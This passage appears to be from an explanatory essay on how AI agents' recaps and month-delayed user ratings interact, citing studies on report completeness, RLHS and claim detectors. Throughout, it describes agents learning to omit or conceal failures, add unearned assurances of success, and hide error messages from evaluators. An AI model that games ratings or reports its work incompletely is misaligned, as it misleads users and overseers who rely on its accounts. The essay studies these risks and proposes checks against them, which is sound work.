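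Whether users notice an omission also depends on the failure. Nearly everyone who missed a flight would notice if the recap left it out, but few would notice if it left out a hotel room that faced the street. If an agent can learn to treat the two differently, training would favor admitting serious failures and leaving out minor ones. Such an agent might look honest to anyone who checked only whether it admitted its worst mistakes.

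Ratings would also reward omissions that have nothing to do with memory. For example, an agent might not mention that it failed to get a refund, and the user might never find out. Concealing a failure could raise ratings more than making the user forget one. If agents trained on delayed ratings began to omit failures, that alone would not be evidence that their recaps caused RIF.

A monthly rating is noisy because it reflects everything the agent did that month. As a rule of thumb, if individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a study needs about 400 ratings for each type of recap to detect a 5-point difference reliably. A popular travel app could collect that many in a day, but a company with 50 employees might never collect enough.

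Some evidence suggests that rewards can favor reassuring descriptions. Yang and colleagues report that Qwen-AgentWorld, a system trained to predict what an agent's software tools would return, learned to add assurances of success to its predictions. This raised its scores from an AI judge without making the predictions more accurate. The case supports only the general point that training can reward a good impression, because the judge was not a person relying on memory.

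### Showing raters what happened

AI researchers had studied a related problem before they turned to agents' reports. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows mathematically that when the people who provide feedback see only part of an AI system's behavior, training can favor systems that make their work look better than it is. In one of the paper's examples, an agent that installs software hides the error messages, so the evaluator sees a log without errors.

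A user who rates an agent from memory also has only part of the evidence, but this user may have seen the failure when it happened and forgotten it later. An agent that writes recaps could then influence what the user remembers, as well as what the user saw in the first place.

Delaying the rating can solve a different problem, that of people rating a chatbot before they know how its advice turned out. Liang and colleagues tested RLHS, their method of training chatbots on ratings given after raters see simulated consequences. Participants consulted a shopping chatbot, decided what to buy, and rated the chatbot. They rated it again after learning whether the product had the features they wanted. People who used a chatbot trained with RLHS were better at getting what they wanted, and were more satisfied, than people who used one trained on immediate ratings.

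Participants gave the second rating just after learning the outcome, so the study did not test recall. It supports asking for ratings once people know how things turned out, but not waiting a month and relying on what they remember. Showing the actual outcomes beside the rating form would save users from having to remember them.

### Complete recaps can still be short

A complete account of what an agent did would be too long to be useful. In the study by Xu and colleagues, the full record averaged about 167,000 characters, roughly 25 times the length of the reports. Even the text visible in the agent's window was about 25,000 characters, and a language model that read all of it scored only 73.6%. People may not read that much. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite earlier research in which users paid less attention to an agent's output as a task went on. They also cite research in which an interface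 designed to help people find an agent's errors improved their confidence more than their accuracy.

Xu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the agents' reports using the full record, at about the same total length. Readers' scores rose only modestly, from 67.2% to 75.5%. Telling the model which kinds of information to prioritize, including failures, made no detectable difference (75.7%). Since the model could consult the full record, these gains don't show that agents would write better reports by themselves.

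In another test by Xu and colleagues, longer summaries recovered more of the missing information. They kept the original reports, added different kinds of summary, and asked about facts that the reports had omitted and that readers could not have worked out. Readers scored 3% with an ordinary summary of about 1,600 characters and 60% with one of about 5,700 characters that prioritized the types of information most often missing. When the prioritized summary was limited to about the length of the ordinary one, the score dropped to 11%.

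These scores reflect how well readers could answer detailed questions about programming, but a user rating a travel agent needs much less detail. A recap can omit most of the steps and still include every outcome. Ten bookings, each with a few words on how it went, would fit on a phone screen. An entry such as "Flight to Porto: missed, rebooked at extra cost" records the failure without explaining what went wrong.

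A brief mention of a failure may also help users remember it more than it helps them answer detailed questions about it. Xu and colleagues found that only mentioning an event did not help readers answer questions about it, while adding evidence from the record raised their scores by 19 points compared with the mention. But in the experiment by Storm and colleagues, seeing the omitted words again occasionally was enough to prevent RIF, so a short line about each failure might still protect the user's memory of it.

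Developers who want complete recaps would also have to reward completeness. Yang and colleagues warn that penalizing only false claims during training favors omission, because an agent can avoid such claims by leaving the subject out. They suggest that evaluators compare overstated, accurate and overly cautious reports of the same work, and score the reports separately from the work. For recaps, evaluators would need to add a fourth version, in which every sentence is true but the failures are missing.

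The detector that Yang and colleagues built found 87% of the false or unsupported claims in a test, and 91% of the claims it flagged were false or unsupported. But it checks only the claims in a report, so it would miss a booking that the report leaves out. A simpler program could compare the recap with the list of jobs the user requested. If the user asked for ten bookings and the recap covers six, the program can flag the other four without judging how well any of them went.

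Even that check would miss failures that aren't in the agent's records. The records may show that the agent issued a valid ticket, but not that the connection was too short and the user missed the second flight. A recap could include such failures only if it also drew on other sources, such as airline data, refund requests and the user's complaints.
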